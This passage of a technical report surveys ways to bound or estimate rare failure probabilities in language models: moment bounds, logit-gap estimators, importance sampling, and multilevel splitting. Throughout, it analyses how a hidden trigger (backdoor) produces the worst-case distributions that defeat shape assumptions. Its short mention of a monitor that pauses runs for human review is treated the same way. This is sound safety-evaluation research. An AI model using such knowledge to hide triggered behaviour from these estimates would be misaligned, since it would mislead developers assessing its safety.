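Real activations are not Gaussian, and heavier tails would narrow the gap between the bounds and the true probability. If rare inputs often produce extreme activations, a target with probability 10⁻⁹ can be much further from the mean, which lowers its bound. Parulekar and Liu found signs of such tails when they tuned an estimator on these models. The estimator's loss was typically five times as high with a Gaussian distribution for the whitened activations as with a heavier-tailed Student-t distribution. But the tails would have to be extremely heavy to make the bounds useful, because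 a two-moment bound of 10⁻⁵ requires the target to be 316 standard deviations from the mean.

### The evidence from logit gaps

The closest published evidence comes from Gaussian Logit Difference, a simple estimator that Wu and Hilton included as a baseline. For each target, it runs the model on 65,536 random inputs, records the gap between the target's logit and the largest logit, and computes the gap's mean and standard deviation. The simplest version would treat the gap as Gaussian and report the probability that it reaches 0.

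Wu and Hilton used a more flexible formula. If r is the ratio of the mean gap to its standard deviation, the estimate is

exp(−(a·r)² + b) + c.

The method also adds a small constant to the standard deviation. For each pairing of model and input distribution, the paper fits the constants to the known probabilities of some targets and scores the method on the others. Cantelli's bound for the same gap is 1/(1 + r²), so the estimate and the bound both depend on r. The estimator's accuracy is therefore a rough test of how well r predicts a target's true probability.

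Gaussian Logit Difference estimated known probabilities only slightly better than a constant guess, which gives every target in a pairing of model and input distribution the same probability. Wu and Hilton score an estimate q of a true probability p by p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. This loss is 0 for a perfect estimate and 2.5 for one about 5 times too low or 32 times too high. The average losses were 2.36 for Gaussian Logit Difference and 2.49 for the constant guess on the 1-layer model, 2.50 and 2.59 on the 2-layer model, and 2.48 and 2.62 on the 4-layer model. The method's average loss was 3% to 5% lower, but the constant guess did better in two of the 24 pairings.

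Wu and Hilton also report the squared error of the logarithm, which is easier to interpret. Its square root corresponds to a typical error of a factor of 11 or 12 for Gaussian Logit Difference and 13 or 14 for the constant.

If the gaps were Gaussian, r would determine the true probability almost exactly, and the method would have been nearly perfect. Sampling error can't explain the failure, because Wu and Hilton note that far fewer than 65,536 samples are enough to estimate the mean and standard deviation accurately. The gaps must therefore have non-Gaussian tails, and those tails must vary between targets. So the figures of 5.2% and 2.7% illustrate the size of the problem but are not predictions for particular targets.

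The result also weakens the case for using loose moment bounds to rank outputs so that a developer can investigate those with the highest bounds first. Cantelli's bound is the same for any two targets with the same r, but on this test bed their true probabilities can easily differ by a factor of ten. The bound based on whitened distance might rank targets better, since it uses the whole covariance matrix to choose a direction, but Gaussian Logit Difference doesn't test that.

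### A floor set by normalisation

The architecture of a language model can also prevent the two-moment bound from becoming small. The test-bed models apply layer normalisation just before computing their logits. This subtracts the mean activation from each activation and then divides by the standard deviation of the activations, so for a layer of n activations, the squared length of the resulting vector is always n.

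Suppose these normalised vectors have a mean of zero and are isotropic, meaning that they vary equally in every direction. The variances add up to the average squared length, n, so the variance in each direction is 1. The space is then already whitened, and every vector the network can produce is exactly √n from the mean. (Subtracting the average removes one direction, which changes 512 to 511 in what follows but makes no practical difference.)

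If a failure event is possible at all, its failure region must contain one of these vectors. The whitened distance is therefore at most √n, and the two-moment bound can't be lower than

1/(1 + n).

For n = 512, this floor is 1/513, or about 0.19%. Reaching the coding firm's target of 10⁻⁸ would require a layer with about 100 million activations. If the kurtosis is at most 3, the same argument gives a floor of 2/(511² + 2), or about 8 × 10⁻⁶, which is still about 800 times the firm's target.

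The two-moment bound can be misleadingly high. Suppose the normalised vectors are equally likely to point in any direction, and a detector raises an alarm when the score in one direction is at least √512/2, half its maximum. The true probability of an alarm is below 10⁻³³, but the bound is 0.78%.

The floor can be lower if the activations are not isotropic. Whitening stretches directions in which the activations hardly vary, so a vector pointing along such a direction can have a very large whitened distance. If the variance in one direction is 0.001, a vector of squared length 512 along it has a whitened distance of about 716, and the bound can fall to 2 × 10⁻⁶. Such vectors must be rare, because the average squared whitened distance still can't exceed 512. Parulekar and Liu confirmed that the test-bed activations are far from isotropic before normalisation, and that a few dimensions have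 a scale orders of magnitude larger than the rest, so a floor of exactly 1/513 is unlikely to apply to these models.

A different floor applies to individual tokens, whatever the covariance. In Wu and Hilton's setup, token j's logit is wⱼ·h with no constant added. If h were the zero vector, every logit would be 0 and all the tokens would tie. The zero vector is therefore on the edge of every token's failure region, so no region can be further from the mean than the zero vector is. With mean μ and covariance Σ, this gives d² ≤ μᵀΣ⁻¹μ, and every token's bound is at least

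1/(1 + μᵀΣ⁻¹μ).

In the toy model with two activations, for example, the worst-case distribution put the failing mass at (0, 0), five standard deviations from the mean, so no token could have a bound below 1/26. If the mean were zero, as in the isotropic case, the bound would be 100% for every token. To get any token's bound down to 10⁻⁹, the mean would have to be at least 31,600 standard deviations from the zero vector.

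Layer normalisation never outputs the zero vector in ordinary operation, but the mean and covariance alone don't rule it out. The floor disappears if the logits include suitable constant terms, or if some combination of the activations is fixed at a value other than zero. Otherwise, a developer can calculate the floor from one mean and one covariance matrix before solving any of the quadratic programs, and so find out whether two-moment bounds are worth computing.

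### Has anyone tried this on a language model?

Nobody appears to have published semidefinite moment bounds for a language model, so these calculations have no direct experimental check. The closest experiment, by Fazlyab and colleagues, used small networks with random weights. They compared their 95% region with 10,000 sample outputs, which is enough to see how well the region fits but too few to measure failures rarer than one in 10,000.

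Recent work on guarantees for full-size language models uses counts of outputs instead of moments. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) bound the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one particular prompt, using Clopper–Pearson intervals, an exact version of the reasoning behind the 3/n rule. Their method uses activations only to decide which possible continuations to explore first. This ordering is especially useful for proving lower bounds when harmful answers are extremely rare.

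### Where a loose bound is still enough

Moment bounds work well when the event requires a value extremely far from the mean, as numerical overflow does. The common 16-bit floating-point format can hold numbers up to 65,504. If an activation has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 before normalisation, the bound from its mean and variance alone on the probability that its magnitude exceeds 65,504 is 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. If its kurtosis is also at most 1,000, which allows for very heavy tails, the bound is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Summing this second bound over 512 such activations gives less than 10⁻¹³.

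The average score over many independent tasks can also be many of its own standard deviations from a threshold. Li and colleagues show that the average of m independent scores with kurtosis κ has a kurtosis of 3 + (κ − 3)/m. For a million tasks and a score with a kurtosis of 101, like the one with the hidden trigger, the average has a kurtosis of 3.0001. One standard deviation of a single score is then 1,000 standard deviations of the average, so the probability that the average rises that far is at most 2 × 10⁻¹². A developer could use this to rule out a general drift towards harmful behaviour across the whole run, but not a single catastrophic task.

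Some safety decisions also don't require proof that a probability is tiny. Suppose a monitor pauses the model for human review whenever a score is at least 10 standard deviations above its mean. Using only the mean and variance, we can prove that the monitor will pause at most 0.99% of runs. If the kurtosis is at most 3, this bound falls to 0.02%. Either bound may be enough for a developer to decide how many reviewers to hire.

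## Which extra assumptions tighten the bound, and would a hidden trigger break them?

The worst-case distributions so far have mostly consisted of a few isolated points because, with m known moments, m + 2 points are always enough to build a worst case. Moucer, Taylor and Bach (2024) cite this result, a 1958 theorem, in *Constructive approaches to concentration inequalities with independent random variables*.

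Sampled activations rarely look like point distributions. *Distributionally robust optimization with polynomial densities* (2018) calls such distributions "unnatural" and notes that they almost always conflict with the available samples. A developer might therefore assume a distribution shape that excludes them. To compare such assumptions, take a standardised score with a threshold of t = 6, where Cantelli's bound is 2.7% and the Gaussian probability is 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰.

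### A single peak

A distribution is unimodal, or single-peaked, if its density never rises as we move away from its highest point, the mode. In the 1820s Carl Friedrich Gauss showed that if the mode is at the mean, then for t above about 1.15,

Pr[|X| ≥ t] ≤ 4/(9t²).

At t = 6 this bound is 1.23%, compared with 2.78% from Chebyshev's inequality, and it is smaller by the same factor of 2.25 at every such threshold. The one-sided version, (4/9)/(1 + t²), improves on Cantelli's inequality by the same factor and gives 1.20%. *Generalized Gauss Inequalities in Optimization and Control* (Goulart, 2014) applies the one-sided version to the heights of Swiss people, with a mean of 171.5 cm and a standard deviation of 7.5 cm. At most 6.3% can be taller than 190 cm, compared with 14.1% without the single-peak assumption. If heights were Gaussian, 0.7% would be taller than 190 cm.

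The small gain follows from Aleksandr Khintchine's 1938 result that every unimodal distribution is a mixture of uniform ones. If the mode is 0, we can generate X by drawing an endpoint Z from some distribution and then picking a uniformly random point between 0 and Z. The average square of that point is Z²/3, so a variance of 1 means that E[Z²] = 3. When |Z| exceeds t, a share 1 − t/|Z| of the segment lies past the threshold. This share is at most 4Z²/(27t²), with equality at |Z| = 3t/2. Averaging over Z gives Gauss's bound, 12/(27t²) = 4/(9t²).

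*A Markovian Gauß Inequality for Asymmetric Deviations from the Mode* (2023) describes the worst case as a point mass at the mode plus a wide, thin slab. At t = 6, the slab holds 1/27 of the probability and runs from −9 to 9, so a third of it is past the threshold on one side or the other. The assumption rules out isolated points but still allows a distribution that is almost as dangerous.

The improvement from assuming a single peak at the mean changes little with higher moments. The simplest bound from the r-th moment is E[|X|ʳ]/tʳ, and this assumption divides it by ((r + 1)/r)ʳ. That factor is 2.25 for r = 2 and 2.44 for r = 4, and never exceeds e, about 2.72.

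*Generalized Gauss Inequalities via Semidefinite Programming* (Van Parys, Goulart and Kuhn, 2016) gives an exact semidefinite program for the largest probability that a unimodal vector falls outside a region defined by linear inequalities. The program resembles that of Vandenberghe and colleagues, but it spreads each piece's mass along a segment from the mode and subtracts the part that falls short of the boundary. A parameter α controls the spread, with a share sᵅ of the mass in the first fraction s of the segment, measured from the mode. Setting α to the number of dimensions gives ordinary unimodality, and letting α go to infinity removes the restriction.

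In 512 dimensions the restriction has almost no effect. For a two-sided threshold in one direction, repeating the calculation above with general α gives

(2/(α + 2))^(2/α)/t².

The bound is Gauss's 4/(9t²) when α = 1, but 0.979/t² when α = 512, only 2% below Chebyshev's. The worst-case segment then ends 1.1% beyond the threshold and has 99.6% of its mass past that threshold, so it is practically an isolated point again. A density that never rises along any line from the mode can still place nearly all its mass far from the mode, because high-dimensional space has much more volume there. To get Gauss's 2.25-fold improvement over Chebyshev, a developer must assume that the score itself has a single peak.

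Taken literally, the assumption that the score is unimodal is false for a language model. As *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals* (2022) notes, a unimodal distribution can have at most one point with positive probability, at the mode. A model with finitely many possible inputs has finitely many possible scores, and each has positive probability. The developer would have to add a little random noise to the score and then prove that the resulting density never rises again after its peak. A histogram of 65,536 samples can show one large peak, but it can't rule out a second peak with probability 10⁻⁶.

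### Symmetry and other convex classes

A class of distributions is convex if any mixture of its members also belongs to it. Popescu (2005), in *A semidefinite programming approach to optimal-moment bounds for convex classes of distributions*, extended the semidefinite method to such classes. The method treats each distribution in a class as a mixture of simple blocks, which are pairs of equal masses at a and −a for distributions symmetric about 0, and uniform segments for single-peaked distributions. The certificate's average over each block only has to be at least the block's failure probability. This is weaker than the original requirement, which applied at every point, so the bound can be lower.

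If the score's distribution is symmetric, the one-sided bound is half of Chebyshev's, or 1/(2t²), which is 1.39% at t = 6. If the distribution also has a single peak, the bound falls to 2/(9t²), or 0.62% at the same t.

A network's outputs are symmetric about 0 by design if the network adds no constants, uses only activation functions that satisfy f(−x) = −f(x), and receives inputs that are as likely as their negatives. Language models are not built this way. Tokens have no negatives, and the test-bed models use the GELU activation function, which passes large positive values almost unchanged and reduces large negative ones nearly to zero.

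### Tails as thin as a Gaussian's

The bound drops sharply only if the assumption limits the tail itself. A standardised score is sub-Gaussian, with the same scale as a standard Gaussian, if

E[exp(λX)] ≤ exp(λ²/2) for every λ.

The certificate is now the exponential exp(λ(x − t)) instead of a polynomial. It is always positive, and it is at least 1 when x ≥ t, so for any λ > 0 the failure probability is at most exp(λ²/2 − λt). The best choice is λ = t, which gives the Chernoff bound

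Pr[X ≥ t] ≤ exp(−t²/2).

At t = 6 this bound is 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, about 15 times the Gaussian probability and nearly the same as the bound from 20 Gaussian moments. The exponential is a sum of all the powers of x, so the assumption restricts every moment at once.

| Assumed besides mean and variance | Bound on Pr[X ≥ t] | At t = 6 | Standard deviations needed for 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/(1 + t²) | 2.7% | 31,600 |
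| Symmetry | 1/(2t²) | 1.4% | 22,400 |
| Single peak | (4/9)/(1 + t²) | 1.2% | 21,100 |
| Single peak and symmetry | 2/(9t²) | 0.62% | 14,900 |
| Sub-Gaussian | exp(−t²/2) | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 6.4 |

For a threshold of 6, the developer needs the inequality only at λ = 6, where it limits the average of exp(6X) to about 66 million. Sampling doesn't help check this limit. Even for a perfectly Gaussian score, nearly all of that average comes from scores between 4 and 8. Very few of 65,536 samples fall in that range, so the sample average is usually more than 90% too low.

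Any score with a limited range is sub-Gaussian, with a scale of at most half the range. But for the isotropic, normalised activations of the previous section, a score in one direction can lie anywhere between −22.6 and 22.6, so this scale is 22.6 and the bound at t = 6 is exp(−36/1024), or 97%.

### Independent parts

Assuming independence tightens the bound because the probabilities of independent events multiply. If failure requires six independent scores all to reach 6, their Cantelli bounds multiply to 1/37⁶, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. Independence also helps when a single score is a sum of independent parts, because the average of the score's exponential is then the product of the averages of the parts' exponentials. Hoeffding's inequality relies on this step. If the score has m independent parts with mean zero, each within ±1/√m, the inequality again bounds the probability that the score reaches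 t by exp(−t²/2).

Hoeffding's bound depends heavily on the range of each part. If each part can reach ±3/√m, the bound at t = 6 rises to 13.5%, which is worse than Cantelli's. Bernstein's inequality, which also uses the variance, gives 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ for 512 such parts.

The set of distributions with independent scores isn't convex. Two scores that are always 0 are independent, and so are two that are always 1, but an equal mixture of these cases makes the scores perfectly correlated. Moucer and colleagues therefore compute upper bounds on the worst case instead of solving for it exactly. One of their methods looks for the best certificate that is a product of one-variable functions, and they show that the usual exponentials are not the best choice. The method improves substantially on Hoeffding's bound when there are few parts.

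Inputs can be independent by design. In Wu and Hilton's test bed, each token is an independent draw, but every final activation may depend on all the tokens before it. McDiarmid's inequality covers this case. If changing token i, in any context, changes the score by at most cᵢ, then

Pr[X ≥ t] ≤ exp(−2t²/(c₁² + c₂² + …)).

For 30 tokens and a threshold of 6, a bound of 10⁻⁸ requires each cᵢ to be at most about 0.36. So the developer would have to prove that changing any one token in any text moves the score by at most about a third of a standard deviation. A model with a trigger phrase would fail this test if the last token of the phrase moves the score from 0 to 6.

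### What is known about real activations

Recent evidence on the shape of transformer activations is limited, and it counts against the stronger assumptions. Parulekar and Liu's estimator requires an assumed distribution for the whitened activations, taken before the final normalisation. They tested several tail thicknesses on the 2-layer model, with 12 targets from each of three input distributions. On hexadecimal text, assuming Gaussian tails made the estimate at least 1,000 times too low for 92% of targets. With a Student-t distribution, whose tails get heavier as its degrees of freedom decrease, the share of targets underestimated this badly was 50% at ten degrees of freedom, 8% at five and about zero at three. The choice mattered much less for the other two input distributions, English words and Python code.

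They also compared independent whitened coordinates with a distribution in which extreme values tend to occur together. On hexadecimal text, using the second distribution reduced the remaining 8% to zero. But 8% of the 12 targets is a single token, so this is only weak evidence that the coordinates depend on one another.

Parulekar and Liu chose a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom as a tuned compromise, not as a measurement of the true tail, but it illustrates how far off a bound could be if its assumption is wrong. A standardised score with that distribution reaches 6 with probability 0.029%, about 19,000 times the sub-Gaussian bound. The much weaker bound of 0.62% still holds because the distribution is symmetric and has a single peak.

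Even the assumption that the distribution has a single peak is doubtful for activation vectors. Parulekar and Liu cite a 2026 method by Abdullaev and colleagues for steering language models that treats activations as several clusters.

### The worst case looks like a hidden trigger

Suppose a model gives ordinary inputs a score of −1/6, and a hidden trigger raises the score to 6. If one input in 37 contains the trigger, the scores have exactly the distribution that attains Cantelli's bound at t = 6. A hidden trigger can therefore produce the distribution's unnatural-looking isolated point, which is a small second cluster of inputs on which the model behaves differently.

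Knowing the kurtosis may not rule out a hidden trigger. By Li and colleagues' result, Cantelli's distribution remains the worst case at t = 6 for any kurtosis limit of about 35 or more. A limit of 3 lowers the bound to 0.16%, but the worst case still consists of ordinary inputs at two values and a rare cluster exactly at the threshold.

The moment bound is loose because it covers triggers of this kind. The shape assumptions lower it by ruling out some or all of them. A single peak at the mean rules out an isolated cluster at 6, however rare. Symmetry allows one only if there is an equally likely cluster at −6, and there is no reason to expect a trigger to produce that. The sub-Gaussian condition allows a cluster at 6 only if its probability is at most 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. A trigger with probability 10⁻⁶ would contribute about 4.3 billion to the average of exp(6X), 66 times the limit set by the condition.

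A developer relies more heavily on an extra assumption when ordinary testing could not have excluded the same triggers. Assuming a single peak lowers the bound from 2.7% to 1.2%, but by the 3/n rule, about 250 clean runs give the same limit at 95% confidence without any assumption about shape. Assuming sub-Gaussian tails lowers the bound to 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, while even 65,536 clean runs only limit the failure probability to 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. The remaining factor of about 3,000 depends entirely on the assumption.

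A real trigger might not form a separate cluster, since its scores could be spread widely enough to blend into the tail. But a developer who assumes a single peak or a thin tail has to know in advance that the trigger's scores blend in this way, and the samples that make the assumption look reasonable are the ones most likely to contain no examples of the trigger.

One could instead assume that the score is sub-Gaussian just for ordinary inputs. If the remaining inputs have total probability ε, the bound at t = 6 is roughly 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ + ε. This is valid, but ε must be at least the trigger's frequency, which is unknown. Goulart notes that the unimodal program can also handle several peaks at specified points, but a developer can't specify the trigger's peak without knowing where it would be. Allowing a peak at the threshold itself could bring back Cantelli's worst case.

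Shape assumptions can still be useful for failures that are extreme cases of ordinary variation, where the assumptions may well be true and the bound can come close to the real rate. But low probability estimation is partly meant to catch models that behave differently on rare inputs, and a bound that assumes there is no such behaviour can't be evidence against it.

### Triggers that must move the score very far

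Moments alone still limit how often a hidden trigger can occur if it has to move the score very far, whatever the shape of the distribution and however the trigger works. If it has to move the score 1,000 standard deviations from its mean, the variance limits the trigger's probability to one in a million, and a kurtosis of at most 3 lowers that limit to 2 × 10⁻¹².

The reply is convincing only where the distance is that large. The developer can't choose the distance freely, because it depends on how much the score ordinarily varies and how far the model must depart from that variation to do harm. Normalisation can also cap the distance, as in the isotropic case, but the cap holds only if the moments include the trigger's contribution.

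A developer could increase the distance by choosing a score that hardly varies on ordinary inputs and jumps when failure occurs. In the extreme case, the score is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and its mean gives a perfectly tight bound because it equals the failure probability p. But proving an upper limit on that mean is the original problem.

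## How do importance sampling and adversarial search compare?

Proving an upper bound on the failure probability is hard, but estimating that probability can take little compute. Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution that makes failure common, then corrects the estimate for the change in distribution. Adversarial search looks for an input that causes a failure and makes no such correction. Both methods rely only on the failures they find, which limits what they can prove.

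### Sampling where failure is common

Let D(x) be the probability of input x under the input distribution, and let F(x) be 1 if the model fails on x and 0 otherwise. The failure probability p is the sum of D(x)F(x) over all inputs. Now choose another distribution Q that gives every failing input some probability. Multiplying and dividing by Q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

p = Σ D(x)F(x) = Σ Q(x) · [D(x)/Q(x)] · F(x).

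The right-hand side is an average over inputs drawn from Q. We can therefore estimate p by drawing n inputs from Q, giving each failing input the weight D(x)/Q(x) and each passing input the weight 0, and averaging these weights. For any such Q, the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its expected value is exactly p.

Suppose an input consists of six independent letters, each of which is "a" with probability 0.1, and the model fails only on "aaaaaa". Then the failure probability p is 10⁻⁶. If the sampling distribution Q makes each letter "a" with probability 0.5, one input in 64 fails on average, and each failure has a weight of (0.1/0.5)⁶ = 6.4 × 10⁻⁵. Counting non-failures as zero, the expected value per input is 6.4 × 10⁻⁵/64 = 10⁻⁶, which equals p. A thousand inputs from Q contain about 16 failures, which gives a standard error of about 25% of p. Plain sampling would need about 16 million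 runs to reach the same standard error.

If the model also fails on "bbbbbb", and "b" has probability 0.1 too, then p = 2 × 10⁻⁶. Raising "a" to 0.5 lowers "b" to 1/18 if all the other letters shrink in proportion, and "bbbbbb" then appears about once in 34 million inputs. A sample of a thousand inputs will almost certainly not include it, and the estimate will be around 10⁻⁶, half the true value. The estimate is too low more than 99.9% of the time, but it is still unbiased, because when "bbbbbb" does appear, it has a weight of 34 and raises the estimate to about 0.034.

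The best possible Q would draw only failing inputs, in proportion to their probability under D. Every weight would then equal p, so a single sample would give p exactly. But constructing this Q requires knowing p and all the failures, so practical methods approximate it.

### Two samplers for language models

Wu and Hilton built two importance samplers for their test bed, where failure means the model gives a chosen target token the highest logit.

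Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) keeps the tokens of an input independent but makes helpful tokens likelier. It measures helpfulness with a gradient, which estimates how much the target's logit would change if we put a different token in a given position. The procedure starts with Q equal to D and repeats these steps 256 times:

1. Draw 256 inputs from Q, run the model on them and compute the importance-sampling estimate for this batch.
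2. Average the gradients over the batch, which gives a helpfulness score for every possible token at every position.
3. Combine these with the scores from earlier batches, reducing a batch's influence by 10% with each new batch. Call the result sᵢ(v) for token v at position i.
4. Update Q so that token v appears at position i with probability proportional to Dᵢ(v) · exp(sᵢ(v)/T).

Here Dᵢ(v) is the token's original probability, and T is a temperature that controls how far Q moves from D. With T = 1, the probability of a token with a score of 5 rises from 0.1% to about 13% if all other tokens score 0. The final estimate is the average over all 256 batches. It is unbiased because each batch is drawn fresh from a distribution whose probabilities are known exactly.

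ITGIS scores each token by its average effect, so it can miss effects that depend on combinations of tokens. Wu and Hilton give the example of a target whose logit is high only when the last two tokens are the same. Individual tokens may not raise the logit on average, even though a matching pair always raises it.

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores whole inputs instead. It makes Q(x) proportional to D(x) · exp(M(x)/T), where M(x) is the target's logit on input x. There are far too many inputs to calculate their probabilities under Q directly, so the method takes a random walk that visits inputs with frequencies close to Q. At each step it picks a random position and uses the gradient at the current input x to propose a replacement token, which gives a new input x′. It moves to x′ with probability r, or with certainty if r is above 1, where

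r = [Q(x′) · φ(x | x′)] / [Q(x) · φ(x′ | x)]

and φ(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ from x. The unknown constant that would make Q's probabilities add up to 1 cancels in this ratio. Wu and Hilton run 32 walks at once, discard the first 1,024 steps of each and keep the next 2,048, for a total of 65,536 inputs.

The weights D(x)/Q(x) do depend on the unknown constant, which Wu and Hilton estimate from the same samples. Substituting their formula gives

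estimate = (sum of exp(−M(x)/T) over the failing samples) / (sum of exp(−M(x)/T) over all samples).

This estimate is a ratio of two random sums, so it isn't exactly unbiased. If the walks visited only failing inputs, it would equal 1 however rare failure was. Wu and Hilton report that how they estimate the constant matters little in practice, because most of the error comes from other steps.

### How accurate are they?

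Wu and Hilton score the samplers as they scored Gaussian Logit Difference, by a formula called the Itakura–Saito loss. For an estimate p̂ of a true probability p, it is

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1.

The loss depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two has the same loss at 10⁻⁹ as at 10⁻⁵. The loss is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that someone who is unsure about p minimizes their expected loss by reporting their average value of p, E[p]. The expected loss is E[p]/p̂ + ln p̂ plus terms that don't involve p̂, and setting its derivative to zero gives p̂ = E[p].

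The loss function penalizes underestimates more than overestimates, and it is infinite for an estimate of zero, which both samplers return whenever they find no failures. Wu and Hilton therefore pass every estimate through the formula a·p̂ᶜ + b before scoring it. They fit the constants a, b and c to the known probabilities of other targets, as they do for Gaussian Logit Difference.

The table gives average losses over the eight input distributions. The figures in brackets are typical errors, calculated from the squared logarithmic errors that Wu and Hilton also report.

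| Model | Constant guess | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 2.49 (factor of 13) | 1.37 (4.4) | 1.55 (6.1) |
| 2 layers | 2.59 (14) | 1.70 (6.0) | 1.65 (5.9) |
| 4 layers | 2.62 (14) | 1.92 (7.5) | 1.48 (5.3) |

On average, ITGIS does better on the 1-layer model, MHIS does better on the 4-layer model, and they are nearly tied on the 2-layer model. Wu and Hilton's explanation is that larger models depend more on interactions between tokens, so a linear approximation describes them less well. Results also differ widely between input distributions. On the 4-layer model, MHIS has a loss of 0.55 on the imitation spelling alphabet, compared with 2.30 for ITGIS, but ITGIS does better on Spanish text, with 1.66 against 2.19.

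### Drawing answers from an unsafe model

Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to a different source of randomness, the model's random choice of tokens. They fix the user's query and estimate how often the model gives a harmful answer, which can be rare even when the query asks for something harmful. On 313 harmful queries, Microsoft's Phi-4 model gave a harmful answer to 1.0% when it always chose the most likely token. With 10,000 random answers to each query, it gave at least one harmful answer to 27.1% of the queries. For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from 1.6% to 74.0%.

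Their Q is a deliberately unsafe version of the same model. They make it by shifting the model's activations in a direction associated with harmful answers, which requires no retraining. The weight of a harmful answer is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one.

A stronger shift produces more harmful answers, but they may be ones the original model would almost never give, and the harmful answers the original model does give become harder to find. Angell and colleagues therefore keep Q close to the original model. They can mix the two models' probabilities at every token and can switch back to the original model after the first few tokens. They use a tenth of the queries to choose the strength of the shift, the mixture and the switching point.

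The resulting estimates match plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of around 10⁻⁴, whereas 500 plain samples would contain no harmful answers 95% of the time.

These comparisons provide little evidence about much rarer events. The reference values come from 10,000 plain samples, which can't measure probabilities far below 10⁻⁴, and Angell and colleagues leave out queries with a reference value of zero. Their lowest estimates therefore haven't been checked directly. For one query, the estimate for Phi-4 was 5.0 × 10⁻¹², and one of 25 harmless-looking rewordings raised it to 1.5 × 10⁻³. The first estimate may be so low only because the harmful answers in the sample were not the ones Phi-4 is most likely to give. Plain sampling did confirm that wording matters. With 100 answers per query, Phi-4 gave at least one harmful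 answer to 5% of 100 queries in their original wording, and to 31% in their worst rewording.

### Splitting one rare event into several common ones

Multilevel splitting reaches rare events in stages. It needs a score that rises on the way to failure, and a series of increasing levels L₁, L₂, … that ends at the failure threshold. The failure probability is then the product

Pr[s ≥ L₁] · Pr[s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁] · …

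If a tenth of the samples at each level reach the next, eight levels are enough for a probability of 10⁻⁸. At each stage, the method discards the samples below the new level, copies the rest and varies the copies at random without letting them drop below that level. With a thousand samples per level, this would take 8,000 runs plus the compute for varying the copies, compared with 3 × 10⁸ runs for plain sampling under the 3/n rule.

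Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use splitting on models they can only query, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. They generate prompts from a random Gaussian vector through a fixed rule based on another model's token representations, so the input distribution is exactly specified. The score is the length of the response or, for open-weight models, its repetitiveness. They report probability estimates from as few as 200 queries, but warn that these estimates describe their artificial prompts and should not be read as rates in deployment.

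For long answers, a partial answer can also serve as a stage. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, generate many answers in parallel and pause at checkpoints to group similar ones. They then give each group about the same number of copies, while keeping the group's total weight fixed. For example, they may replace a partial answer that has 1% of the weight with ten copies that have 0.1% each. If three copies become harmful answers, those three add 0.3% to the estimate. Every token still comes from the original model, and the estimate is unbiased however they form the groups.

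The test used a 33-million-parameter story-writing model that continues one of its prompts with a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. Each method was run 40 times, with 14,336 samples per run. The average estimate was within 5% of the reference value for the three best ways of grouping, and 35% too high for the method of Angell and colleagues. This difference means little, because the reference value is based on only about 13 toxic stories, and the standard deviation between runs was larger than the probability being estimated for every method.

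The standard deviations are more informative. Plain sampling with the same budget would have a standard deviation of 2.9 × 10⁻⁵. The best grouping reduced this to 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, which plain sampling would need about twice as many samples to match. The method of Angell and colleagues had a higher standard deviation than plain sampling, at 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, but it returned zero in only 11% of runs, whereas plain sampling would do so in about 84%. When Liu and colleagues grouped the answers at random, 91% of runs returned zero, so the benefit depends on recognising promising answers early.

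Their method stays more accurate when the definition of harm changes. On another prompt, they lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the true probability from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. Reusing their old samples gave estimates within 15% of the new value, while the samples from the unsafe model gave an estimate 58% too low. A model built to produce one kind of harm may rarely produce the other kinds that a revised detector counts.

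Parulekar and Liu move the splitting into activation space. They record the activations of 65,536 ordinary inputs just before the final normalisation, whiten them and fit a heavy-tailed distribution. They start with 2,000 activation vectors, repeatedly raise the level so that 40% survive, and copy the survivors. At each level, they vary the copies with 900 small random steps that follow the gradient of the fitted distribution. Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 levels. The method needs three to seven times as much computing time per target as Wu and Hilton's samplers, but it doesn't have to find text that makes the model fail.

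Parulekar and Liu also compare the methods without Wu and Hilton's fitting step, because a developer who knew enough true probabilities to fit a, b and c would have little need for an estimator. Without the fit, ITGIS and MHIS often return zero for the rarest targets, so Parulekar and Liu use a family of losses that stay finite when the estimate is zero and have an adjustable penalty for underestimates. The table shows average losses under two settings, one that penalizes over- and underestimates about equally and one that penalizes underestimates more, roughly as the Itakura–Saito loss does. It includes Quadratic Logit Decomposition, an estimator from Wu and Hilton that extrapolates from sampled activations.

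| Method | 1 layer, equal penalties | 1 layer, underestimates cost more | 4 layers, equal penalties | 4 layers, underestimates cost more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting in activation space | 17 | 670 | 28 | 4,500 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 67 | 8 | 47 | 860 |
| ITGIS | 225 | 84,000 | 707 | 540,000 |
| MHIS | 456 | 310,000 | 380 | 280,000 |

Splitting ranks first when overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally. When underestimates are penalized more heavily, Quadratic Logit Decomposition ranks above splitting because its errors are mostly overestimates. The two importance samplers rank last in every column, although they had the lowest losses in Wu and Hilton's comparison. Most of this reversal comes from the fit, which replaces each zero with a constant b chosen from known answers.

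Splitting also depends on the score rising gradually towards failure. In the earlier example, the score follows a standard Gaussian, except that a hidden trigger with probability 10⁻⁶ sets it to 100. The starting samples probably contain no triggers, and small changes to an ordinary input with a high score are unlikely to produce one. Splitting would therefore move up the Gaussian tail and give an estimate far below 10⁻⁶.

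### What a positive estimate proves

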